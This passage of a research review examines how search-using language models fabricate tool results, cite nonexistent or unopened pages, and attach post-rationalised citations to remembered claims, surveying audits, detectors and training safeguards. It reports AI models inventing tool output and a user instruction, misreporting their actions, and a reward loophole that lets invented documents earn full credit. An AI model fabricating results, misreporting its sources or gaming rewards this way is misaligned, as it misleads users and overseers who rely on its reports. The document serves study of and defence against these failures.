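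Progress on factual questions is less clear. Without search, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number" of cases of the model confidently stating an answer it was unsure of. A model can evidently get better at reporting what its tools did without becoming more likely to say when it doesn't know something.

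Bug reports suggest that invented tool results also affect users in everyday work. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial web page, collects such reports about Anthropic's coding tool. In one, the model reportedly made up tool output and an instruction from the user after some tool calls in a batch were cancelled or appeared empty. These reports can't show how common the problem is, because users don't file them when tool results are accurate.

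### Why the rates can't be compared

Opus 4.6's failure rate varies widely with the measure, from about 74 per cent on prompts designed to provoke invented inputs to 0.59 per cent in a search for blatant false reports during training. Neither is the rate at which a typical user would encounter an invented result.

The research papers also disagree about what counts as an error. The table applies their rules to three kinds of answer.

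| Answer | Error for *SOAR*? | Error for Kaynar and colleagues? | Error for Yin and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, but credited to results that don't contain it | Yes | No | Their test has no such results |
| Wrong, but calculated faithfully from half the data | Probably not | Yes | Their test has no such data |
| Correct, and openly given from memory | Probably | No | Yes |

The Paris answer belongs in the first row and the sales total in the second. An average of the published rates would mix claims attributed to the wrong source, false claims attributed to the right source, and answers that misled nobody. The rates also come from different models, tasks and judges. Kaynar and colleagues found that two judge models agreed on the exact kind of behaviour in 67 per cent of 216 runs, but in 94 per cent when they only had to compare the final answer with the known one.

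Still, these studies show that most of the errors attributed to self-search can occur without it. Small agents trained on real search results attribute facts to those results that the results don't contain, and released models invent tool results and misreport what they did. The best available baseline for a small search agent is Search-R1, which fabricated evidence in 16 per cent of rollouts, but this figure applies only to the same base model, questions, retriever and judge. An SSRL agent with the same rate under those conditions would be no worse than one trained on real search.

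Researchers could make that comparison fairly cheaply by connecting an SSRL agent to SOAR's retriever and giving its rollouts to the same judge. They would have to use real search results, because the judge would probably pass almost any answer that agreed with results the agent had written itself. By the usual statistical standards, about 1,450 questions per agent would be enough to detect a rise from 16 to 20 per cent. Repeating the training several times would cost more, but without it a difference between two agents might only reflect chance variation between training runs.

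## Do research agents cite pages that do not exist or were never opened?

Research agents sometimes cite pages that do not exist, and far more often cite pages they never opened. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems had probably never existed. A later audit of tool logs found that four commercial models had opened only 1 to 28 per cent of the pages they cited. This evidence comes from general research agents, not SSRL models.

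### Four possibilities behind one link

SSRL's models give short answers, whereas a research agent writes a long report with links to its sources. Suppose the agent writes that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and links to a page about the award. There are four possibilities, and each takes different evidence to establish.

| What happened | What settles it | Limits of that evidence |
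| --- | --- | --- |
| The address never existed | A failed request, and no copy in a web archive | Archives miss many real pages |
| The page exists, but the agent never fetched it | The log of the agent's tool calls | The agent may have read an extract in the search results |
| The agent fetched the page, but it doesn't support the claim | The text of the page | The page may have changed since |
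| The agent fetched the page and it supports the claim, but the claim came from memory | An intervention, such as altering the page to see whether the claim changes | Outsiders can rarely control what a commercial agent reads |

The last row describes a post-rationalised citation, which the agent attaches to a claim it already had. A reader can't detect it from the finished report, because the link works and the page agrees with the claim.

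Explaining a dead link requires a log of the agent's actions, because an agent can produce one whether or not it opened the page. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents on long web-search tasks, gives an example of each case. When asked for a link to buy a product on Amazon, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research supplied one without visiting Amazon. In another task, OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, reached the correct page about a fellowship but then reported an address that was wrong by a few words.

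In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had agents write literature reviews and checked their references. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a search engine and a page reader, cited a ResearchGate address for an ordinary claim about using cameras to count bus passengers. The address contained a plausible title and serial number, but the page didn't exist.

OpenAI's Deep Research cited a real paper on training models to write database queries and described its reward scheme correctly, but credited it to "Kulkarni et al.", although none of its authors had that name. Checking the link alone would not have revealed the error. A Kulkarni had published on the same subject elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that the name came from the model's training data. If so, the model combined a retrieved finding with a remembered author in a single sentence.

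### Separating invented addresses from dead ones

Rao and colleagues request each address. If the request fails, they look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so they class the address as stale. If the archive has no copy, they class it as hallucinated. The developers of the DeepResearch Bench benchmark had already collected answers to 100 research questions, and Rao and colleagues applied their test to those answers. The table shows seven of the ten systems, all older than today's leading models.

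| System | Addresses | Failed (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Stale (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
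| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Gemini's deep research agent cited about 113 addresses per question, so at its rate an average report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent averaged one or two invented addresses. Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents, which search in many steps, invent addresses more often than simpler systems (10.7 against 4.8 per cent). However, they tested only two such agents, and 73 per cent of the addresses those two cited came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

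About 109 addresses from four OpenAI models with search failed, and none counted as stale links because the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models write addresses without using their search results. Self-search training might produce this pattern, but so would any other habit of writing addresses from memory. The complete absence of stale links could also be due to a fault in matching addresses to the archive, for instance if these systems add tracking codes that the archive has never recorded.

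The true rates could be higher or lower than the measured ones, which the researchers call lower bounds. The test wrongly counts an address as invented if a real page has disappeared and the archive never saved it, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. But the test doesn't count an address as failed if the site refuses automated visitors. The researchers defend this choice with a second check using browser software, in which 99.7 per cent of a sample of such addresses were "not dead". However, 84 per cent of the sample led only to a paywall or a similar barrier, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. ResearchGate often refuses automated visitors, so the test could easily miss an invented address like the one about bus passengers.

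The paper's larger dataset is less useful for measuring how often models invent addresses, because the researchers took the addresses from the output of the models' search tools, not from the written answers. It contains 168,021 addresses from three models that answered expert questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2 per cent failed, with rates from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. A model can't have invented an address that its search tool returned, so these failures probably reflect outdated search indexes more than fabrication.

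### Working links and unsupported claims

More recent models seem to produce fewer bad addresses. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with search. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 per cent of links worked. So at most about 6 per cent of the addresses from any of these 11 models were invented, unless some invented ones happened to open a page. The true share is probably lower, because the failed links also include dead and blocked pages.

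Support was much weaker, with a judge model rating the cited page as backing the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, since the judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the agent had cited it for all of them.

Citations supported their claims less often when agents searched for longer. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the check for support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92 per cent of the links worked at every limit, so testing the links alone would not have revealed the decline. The samples may be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because the completion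 rates in its main comparison all match whole numbers out of 30.

### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a short program called urlhealth that requests an address, looks it up in the archive and reports whether the page is live. Three models could use it to check and replace their links while answering 435 questions. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

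The improvement is large, but the final rates are uncertain. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, and another table in the paper still lists 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably hallucinated. How well the remedy works also depends on the model. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, over as many as 14 rounds.

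The program tests only whether a page exists, so after it rejects an invented link, a model can find any working page on the subject and attach that instead. The new page may support the claim, but if the claim came from memory, the citation is post-rationalised.

### Pages that agents cite without opening

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) used tool logs to check whether a research agent had opened each cited page while preparing its report. The results below come from 65 questions about AI research.

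| System | Cited links | Opened (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QUEST | 294 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 611 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 496 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,277 | 0.9 |
| DR Tulu | 1,082 | 0.5 |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open-source research agents, and the others are commercial models with search tools. The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, but Google's interface doesn't show which pages the agent opens.

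Apart from QUEST, the systems in the table cite mostly from search results, which include extracts from the pages, so these low rates don't mean that the agents made up their sources. Luna's extracts had a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. The Claude models may have seen more, but Anthropic encrypts the page content in its search results, so the logs don't show how much.

A high rate of opening cited pages doesn't prove careful reading either. When QUEST opens a page, a second model reads it and passes back selected passages and a short summary. Counting page openings also takes care, because the OpenAI logs record many of them inside the results of other tool calls. Counting only the listed actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

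An agent that has seen only an extract of a page may learn from it that the page covers the right subject, then fill in the details from memory. The log wouldn't show which details the agent had added.

Singha Roy and colleagues mainly studied a different fault, in which reports draw firmer conclusions than their sources support. Giving the models full documents helped only modestly, reducing the share of conclusions that lacked an important qualification from 29 to 23 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 51 per cent for Sonnet 5. When the researchers also told the models to keep their conclusions within the evidence, the shares fell to 12 and 25 per cent respectively.

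### Where citation errors enter a report

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind on 20 questions. They compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, and looked for unsupported claims, reliance on uncited material, and missing or incomplete citations.

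| System | Orchestrator sentences with errors (%) | Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator (%) | Final-report errors that were unsupported claims (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 30.9 | 84.7 | 31 |
| MS-Agent | 16.8 | 52.6 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5 | 100 | 95 |

AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8 per cent of its sentences, more than twice the orchestrator's rate, yet most errors in the final report are traced to the orchestrator. Part of the reason may be that the tracing method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made an error. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

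Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were in the citations rather than the claims. For example, MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model at every stage, often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the models' ability, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

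Two simple changes to AI-Q slightly raised the share of claims that their citations supported. The share rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent when the orchestrator received extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and to 69.6 per cent with an instruction not to use uncited information. These gains are tentative because each figure has a standard error of three to four points.

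The researchers remove invented addresses before scoring the citations, so the study can't show where those addresses enter. They identify invented addresses by comparing the cited addresses with the log of addresses the system retrieved. If the log is complete, this check doesn't require a web archive or a judge model.

### Could self-search training make this worse?

It is unclear whether any of the audited systems learned from self-written search results. The audits examine reports, links and logs, and none connects its error rates to a particular training method.

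SSRL neither rewards nor penalises made-up URLs directly, because its models give short answers without citations. Any effect on citations in long reports would have to be indirect.

Such an effect is plausible because SSRL trains a model to go straight from a query to text that looks like search results, sometimes with a phrase such as "According to Wikipedia". A long report needs sources for many claims, and a model with this habit might write a plausible address as readily as it writes a plausible result. SSRL also gives it no practice in copying addresses from real results. Even a small tendency would matter in a long report. If each address had a 1 per cent chance of being imaginary, about a third of reports with 41 links, the average for OpenAI's agent, would contain at least one. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

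The habit might not carry over, however. The SSRL transcript that credits Wikipedia and IMDb gives only their names, which are much easier to produce than full web addresses. A developer who wanted long reports would probably train the model further on reports with citations, and that training could outweigh what the model learned from short trivia questions. If real search results included addresses, the model could also copy those.

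Models were inventing references well before SSRL. In a 2023 study cited by Rao and colleagues, Walters and Wilder found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's scholarly references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Self-search seems most likely to add to the problem if a developer uses an SSRL-trained model to write long reports without training it further.

Software could prevent most invented addresses, regardless of how the developer trained the model. *DeepRubric* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a prompt that allows an agent to open only addresses that an earlier search returned. The agent cites retrieved extracts by ID instead of writing out addresses. The prompt forbids invented IDs, and a program could enforce this by rejecting any ID that isn't in the retrieval log. With an SSRL model, the software would also have to stop the model after each query,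 because the model might otherwise write the results and their IDs itself.

Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which agents could cite only pages they had visited. This would have removed 81 per cent of Luna's links and 98 per cent of Sonnet 5's in the audit by Singha Roy and colleagues, so agents would have to open many more pages or cite far fewer. Either rule would stop an agent from citing a page that does not exist, but the agent could still cite a real page for a claim it remembered.

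## Can anyone tell whether a claim was read or remembered?

Researchers can often tell whether a model read or remembered a claim, but only by changing what the model reads and asking the same question again. Nobody can reliably tell from a finished answer, even with a full record of the pages the model fetched. The evidence comes from experiments on people and ordinary language models, and none tested an SSRL-trained model.

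### Reality monitoring in people

In *Reality Monitoring*, the psychologist Marcia Johnson recalls an early experiment in which people heard a story about a spy who threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Afterwards they were likely to believe they had heard that the spy burned the document. The story didn't say this, and the fireplace may not even have been lit. The listeners had remembered their own inference as part of the story. Johnson and Carol Raye named the processes by which people tell real events from imagined ones "reality monitoring". An agent makes a similar mistake to the listeners' when it adds a remembered detail to what a page says and cites the page as the source.

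*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains that, in Johnson's theory, memories are not labelled with their source, so people have to infer it from cues. A memory full of sights and sounds probably came from perception, while one with traces of mental effort probably came from imagination. These cues fail when the two kinds of memory are alike. In an older experiment, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to think they had heard the imagined words if they had imagined them in the speaker's voice.

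A study by Garrison and colleagues suggests that people can remember an item well and still be wrong about where it came from. They gave 45 people familiar word pairs, some complete, such as "Laurel and Hardy", and others with the second word missing, which participants had to supply. Soon afterwards, participants got the first word again and had to decide whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not met the pair at all. They recognised more of the pairs they had completed themselves (89.8 against 82.8 per cent), but when they made errors, they were more likely to take an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

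Self-search loosely resembles imagining words in the speaker's voice, because the model writes its own memories in the style of search results. However, a person may later remember the effort of imagining a word, whereas ordinary training doesn't require a model to keep track of which document a fact came from.

### The same test for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models from the Gemma and Llama families a version of the word-pair test. Sometimes the model received both words and had to copy the second. At other times it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word came from the user (external) or the model (internal).

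When asked immediately which words they had produced, every model identified all of them correctly. In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the words they had received but only 38 per cent of their own. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both, so the 38 per cent score reflects a strong tendency to credit words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

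After allowing for this tendency, Ranjan and colleagues found most of the models could barely distinguish the two sources. Llama 3.3 70B was much better, which suggests the necessary information was still in the conversation and the other models failed to use it. Telling the models whether each answer was right raised average accuracy on their own words to 57 per cent, but lowered it to 57 per cent on the words they had received. After the delay, the models' stated confidence didn't predict whether an answer was correct.

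This test should have been easy, because the words stayed in the model's context and it could in principle look back to check who had written each one. A model has no such record for a fact it recalls from training. The test is closer to asking a self-searching model which information blocks it wrote. Even that could be harder, because a chat normally marks each turn as the user's or the model's, while SSRL uses the same tags for real and self-written results. Word pairs are also much simpler than web pages, and Ranjan and colleagues leave retrieved documents to later research. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of where a claim came from.

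### Citations added after the fact

Each citation in an answer implies that the model got the claim from the linked page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose a model retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. Almost any model knows the answer without either document. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is post-rationalised, so it meets the first two conditions but not the third. If the model cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation also fails to support the answer,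 and a reader can detect that failure.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Wallat and colleagues studied a model that wrote its answer and citations together, and found that up to 57 per cent of the citations were post-rationalised, meaning that the model attached them to statements it had not drawn from the cited passages. They took a statement the model had already written, inserted it into a passage that gave no evidence for it, and checked whether the model then cited that passage. The 57 per cent figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the error, so it is a poor estimate of how often models do this in ordinary use.

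### Changing the date and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the third condition more directly, with a method they call counterfactual value substitution. They gave a model five retrieved passages and had it answer a question. They then took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, it had used its memory, because the passages no longer contained that value.

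One question asked when Apple made the first iPhone. The researchers had changed the year in the passages from 2007 to 1967. Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967" and cited two passages. This error shows that the model took the year from the passages. Another question asked when the Seljuk Empire began. The edited passages gave 1866, but the same model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

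The table gives the results for about 420 to 500 claims per model.

| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Remembered claims with a citation (%) | Claims from passages with a citation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

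Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often. The difference between the smallest and largest models is clear, but the margins of error for the three largest overlap. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they had remembered, about the same rate as for claims they had read. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it has a citation. A general inability to cite does not explain these errors, because when the same four models took a value from the passages, 86 to nearly 100 per cent of their citations pointed to a passage that contained it.

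### How far to move the date

The rates depend heavily on how far the new date is from the true one. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes to the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B: claims from memory (%) | Qwen2.5-14B: claims from memory (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2 | 13.3 |
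| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The models and questions are the same in every row, so the increase must come from the edits. A model that rejects an iPhone from 1967 shows good judgement, but the test counts the rejection as reliance on memory. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. The smallest edits come closest to measuring whether a claim was read or remembered, because a model has little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off.

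The Seljuk example is an extreme case. The software treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and scaled all others up or down, so it moved the medieval empire's founding date by 829 years. The model may have relied on its memory only because the passages had become absurd. Such faults were rare, and excluding the affected claims lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2 to 8.0 per cent.

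An early version of the test had a more serious fault. It changed the dates in the body of each passage but not in its title, so a model could read 2016 in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and be marked as having used its memory. The researchers noticed this when people who labelled answers without seeing the automatic labels kept disagreeing with those labels. Correcting the fault cut the measured rate of memory use from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for Llama.

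In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave a kind of answer the test hadn't allowed for. It reported the false date, gave the date it remembered, and added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as read because the model did report what the passages contained. Excluding them would have raised the model's rate of reliance on memory from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent. Human reviewers tended to judge such answers differently. In a check of this model's answers, the majority of reviewers agreed with the automatic label 83 per cent of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the reviewers thought the model had used its memory, while the label gave the passages as the source.

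The test also leaves out many claims. It needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, which was true of roughly 70 per cent of answers in the main question set but only 17 and 22 per cent in two others. Among the answers it could test, the researchers discarded about a fifth because the model didn't clearly give either date. The test can't detect a model that fills a gap in its search results from memory, as the Search-R1 agent did with Paris, because the results contain no such fact to edit. The judge in *SOAR* looks for those cases but can't detect reliance on memory when the search results contain the same fact, so the two methods would work well together.

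Even a perfect edit to the date in the passages shows only whether the model follows the passages or its memory when the two disagree. In the original run they usually agreed, so either might have been enough to produce the date. Both may also have contributed, in which case the claim has no single source.

### Why checking support does not help

The usual way to verify a citation is to have a second model judge whether the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support could identify remembered claims. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen remembered claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The support checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance, and three other checkers did about as badly.

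In ordinary use, this failure is unavoidable. A post-rationalised citation supports its claim by definition, so a flawless checker would approve it.

But the experiment doesn't quite show this, because the edit removed the remembered date from every passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed date, while 96.5 per cent of the cited claims that came from the passages did. A program that searched the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed the contradiction, and on average it rated the remembered claims as better supported than those from the passages. Abbas and colleagues deny that a weak checker explains the result, but in this test it must explain at least part of it. A better checker would catch the mismatched dates here, but it still couldn't tell whether a claim was read or remembered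 when the passage and the model's memory agree.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and those probabilities contain some information about provenance. Suppose a model gives a date a probability of 60 per cent without any passages and 70 per cent with them. It evidently knew the date already. If the probability rises from 2 to 90 per cent, the passages made the difference. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

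Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting remembered claims. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value, and averaged an AUROC of 0.79. Comparing predictions over whole sentences gave 0.67 to 0.70, because the value is only one of a dozen or so tokens and the rest dilute the signal. Removing one passage at a time and measuring the effect gave about 0.61. Removing a passage changes little when the model remembers the value, but also when several passages contain it.

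The model's confidence with the passages present did not help show whether a claim was read or remembered. Once a passage supplies a date, the model gives it with high confidence, whether or not it could have produced the date without the passage. Monitoring confidence only in the normal run would therefore miss the difference, so a developer has to run the model a second time without the passages.

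Remembered claims are uncommon, so false alarms are a serious problem even for a detector that scores 0.79. If 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, a detector of roughly this quality might catch 60 per cent of them and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. It would then raise 48 correct alarms and 184 false ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be right.

Whether such warnings are worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a remembered claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, and a share p of the flags are correct, the average benefit of a flag is

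p × c − (1 − p)

Flagging reduces the total harm from errors only when p, the share of flags that are correct, is greater than 1 / (1 + c), where c is how many times as bad a missed claim is as a false flag. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags have to be correct. The best result for any model was 45 per cent, so flagging did more harm than good. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Flagging then reduced total harm by 32 per cent for the largest Qwen model but brought no benefit for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

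The detector struggles because it measures what the model knows rather than what it used. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages. It still followed the edited passages for 191 of these, so a rule that treated every known fact as a remembered claim would be wrong for 87 per cent of them. Among these 220 claims, the detector's AUROC falls to 0.65.

In practice, the method would also have to find the part of an answer to examine. When the researchers made it search an answer for the most suspicious number, its AUROC on this model fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Outsiders can't apply the method to most leading commercial models because the companies don't disclose the necessary probabilities.

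### Signs inside the model

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, to predict whether a passage had probably been in its training data. They ran each model with and without the passage in its context and reduced the change in the last token's internal state at each selected layer to a single number. A simple classifier made the prediction from these numbers.

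The test used 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. Half came from copies of Wikipedia made before late March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from material dated after the start of February 2018. Across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on the same scale as AUROC. Simpler methods, which measure how predictable the text is to the model, scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Adding features from the model's visible output made almost no difference, so nearly all the signal was internal.

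Yu and colleagues say their method can't tell which source a model used for a particular answer. A model that saw a passage in training may still read it carefully when it appears again, and one that never saw it may know the same facts from elsewhere. The result suggests that familiar text leaves a trace inside the model. To identify the source of an answer, someone would still have to show that the trace is different when the model ignores the text and answers from memory.

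The trace may not reflect familiarity either. The two groups of passages differ in age as well as in likely exposure, so the classifier could be distinguishing older articles from newer ones. The signal largely survived when the researchers repeated the test with passages on similar topics, but matching topics doesn't remove the difference in dates.

In their tests on other collections, the classifier scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books but did no better than chance on another set of Wikipedia passages, from a benchmark called MIMIR. They attribute the failure to the way MIMIR mixes up exposure in training with where the documents came from. But they describe the book collection as also dividing its texts by source, and the classifier worked there. Alternatively, the models may have seen both groups of MIMIR passages in training, which would leave no difference for the classifier to detect.

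### What a tool log can prove about self-search

A tool log shows whether the software retrieved the page, which is the first of the three conditions for a faithful citation. If the log also stores the retrieved text, anyone can check the second condition by reading it. The log doesn't show whether the third condition is met, because it records what the model received, not what influenced its answer.

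A log is therefore better evidence that a model didn't read something than that it did. If a complete log contains no trace of a cited page, the model can't have got the claim from that page during the rollout. If a value appears nowhere in the retrieved text, the model must have remembered it, calculated it or made it up, as with the 105 goals in the footballer transcript. If the value does appear, the log proves that the model read it only when the model could not have known it already, as with an event after its training or a false date that researchers planted.

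When real search results replace only some of the results an SSRL model writes itself, the log also has to record whether each block came from the model or from a real search. Even then, the model can copy a fact from one kind of block to the other, for instance by repeating a date from a real extract in results it writes itself.

Researchers could apply the date test to these models without asking them for citations. For the question about who was president when Citibank was founded, the software could change the founding year in the search results from 1812 to 1835. A model that relied on the results should then search for the president in 1835 and answer Andrew Jackson. If it still gave the correct answer, James Madison, it would probably be using its memory. The software would have to make the same change in every later result, since the model can search again and find the original date.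 It would also have to stop the model from writing its own results, because the model could include the original date from memory.

Three of the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested are instruction-tuned models that Fan and colleagues also trained with SSRL. Without that training, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory at rates of 8.3, 8.2 and 15.7 per cent. Running the date test before and after training, with the same prompt and search results, could show whether self-search training raises these rates. The prompt must stay the same because adding four example answers to it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 5.4 to 12.6 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory most often, and it was the only model whose accuracy fell when Fan and colleagues connected it to real search after SSRL. It may rely too much on memory, but a match in a single model could easily be a coincidence.

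SSRL would make the detector that compares predictions with and without the passages harder to use. SSRL trains models to recall answers, so a trained model should know more of them before it sees any passages. The detector would then tend to flag more of the model's claims, even if the model read the passages as carefully as before. Removing the passages also wouldn't leave an SSRL model with an empty context, because it has learned to write its own search results.

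## How can training keep memory and retrieved evidence apart?

The most dependable way to keep memory and retrieved evidence apart is to let only the search tool write search results, because this rule doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Training can also teach the model to label what it recalls, or reward citations that match retrieved pages. Agents trained this way have become more accurate, but it's less certain that they make fewer false claims about their sources. *SOAR* reported a drop in evidence fabrication from 16 to 4 per cent, but a more lenient test may explain part of it. All of this evidence comes from agents trained with real search, not from SSRL models.

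### Only the search tool writes search results

Search-R1 already follows this rule by stopping the model at the end of each query. The rule matters more for an SSRL model than for most, because it has learned to keep writing past that point. If it opens an information block anyway, the software can delete the block before the model reads it back.

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar rule into both the prompt and the reward. The prompt tells the model to wait for the search results and not to write the result tags itself. A rollout loses 2 points if the model writes document text without first searching, while a correct answer earns only 1 point.

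The penalty has a loophole, because a correct rollout can also earn a bonus of up to 2 points for using the fewest searches. As the formulas stand, a model that invents its documents, never searches and guesses correctly could still total 1 point, the same as a model that searches properly, answers correctly and earns no bonus. Using software to delete the invented documents avoids this problem.

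Numbering the results makes invented citations easy to catch. In the prompt from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), each Wikipedia passage has an ID combining the search number and the passage's position in the results. If the model searched only twice, a citation to passage 3-1 must be false, and a program could reject it without reading any passages.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) goes further and limits the model's choice to papers it has retrieved. The model has at most five actions to find the paper that a passage of scientific writing cites. If the search service fails, the model receives an error message and can try again, so it practises handling failed searches, which self-search never allows. But the reward depends only on the final choice, so a model that recognises the cited paper from memory and searches for its title gets the same reward as one that discovers it by searching.

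### Questions that memory cannot answer

Developers can also make memory less useful during training. Li and colleagues describe training sets built from recent news and scientific papers, and others that replace names and dates with vague descriptions so that a simple lookup fails. Some developers test how often a model can already answer each question and discard the easy ones.

When questions are chosen to be hard to answer from memory, an outcome reward favours agents that find the answer over agents that rely on memory. This advantage fades for questions about recent news, because the news becomes part of later models' training data. Describing a fact vaguely makes it harder to look up but doesn't remove it from the model's memory. SSRL can't use this approach because it needs questions that the model can answer from memory.

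### How SOAR labels memory

*SOAR* lets the agent use its memory, but marks remembered facts as such. When the agent writes a query, the search runs as usual while a separate call prompts the same model to list relevant facts from memory. The software puts both into the information block, with the remembered facts labelled "internal" and the search results "external".

The separate call receives only the query and a fixed prompt, not the agent's earlier reasoning. This should make the model less likely to shape what it recalls to fit a tentative answer, as it can in self-search. The prompt forbids guessing but requires an exact number of facts, so a model that can't recall enough has to either guess or give too few.

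The agent can then search again or finish. Before answering, it must write either "internal" or "external" to declare which kind of information it used. The reward is

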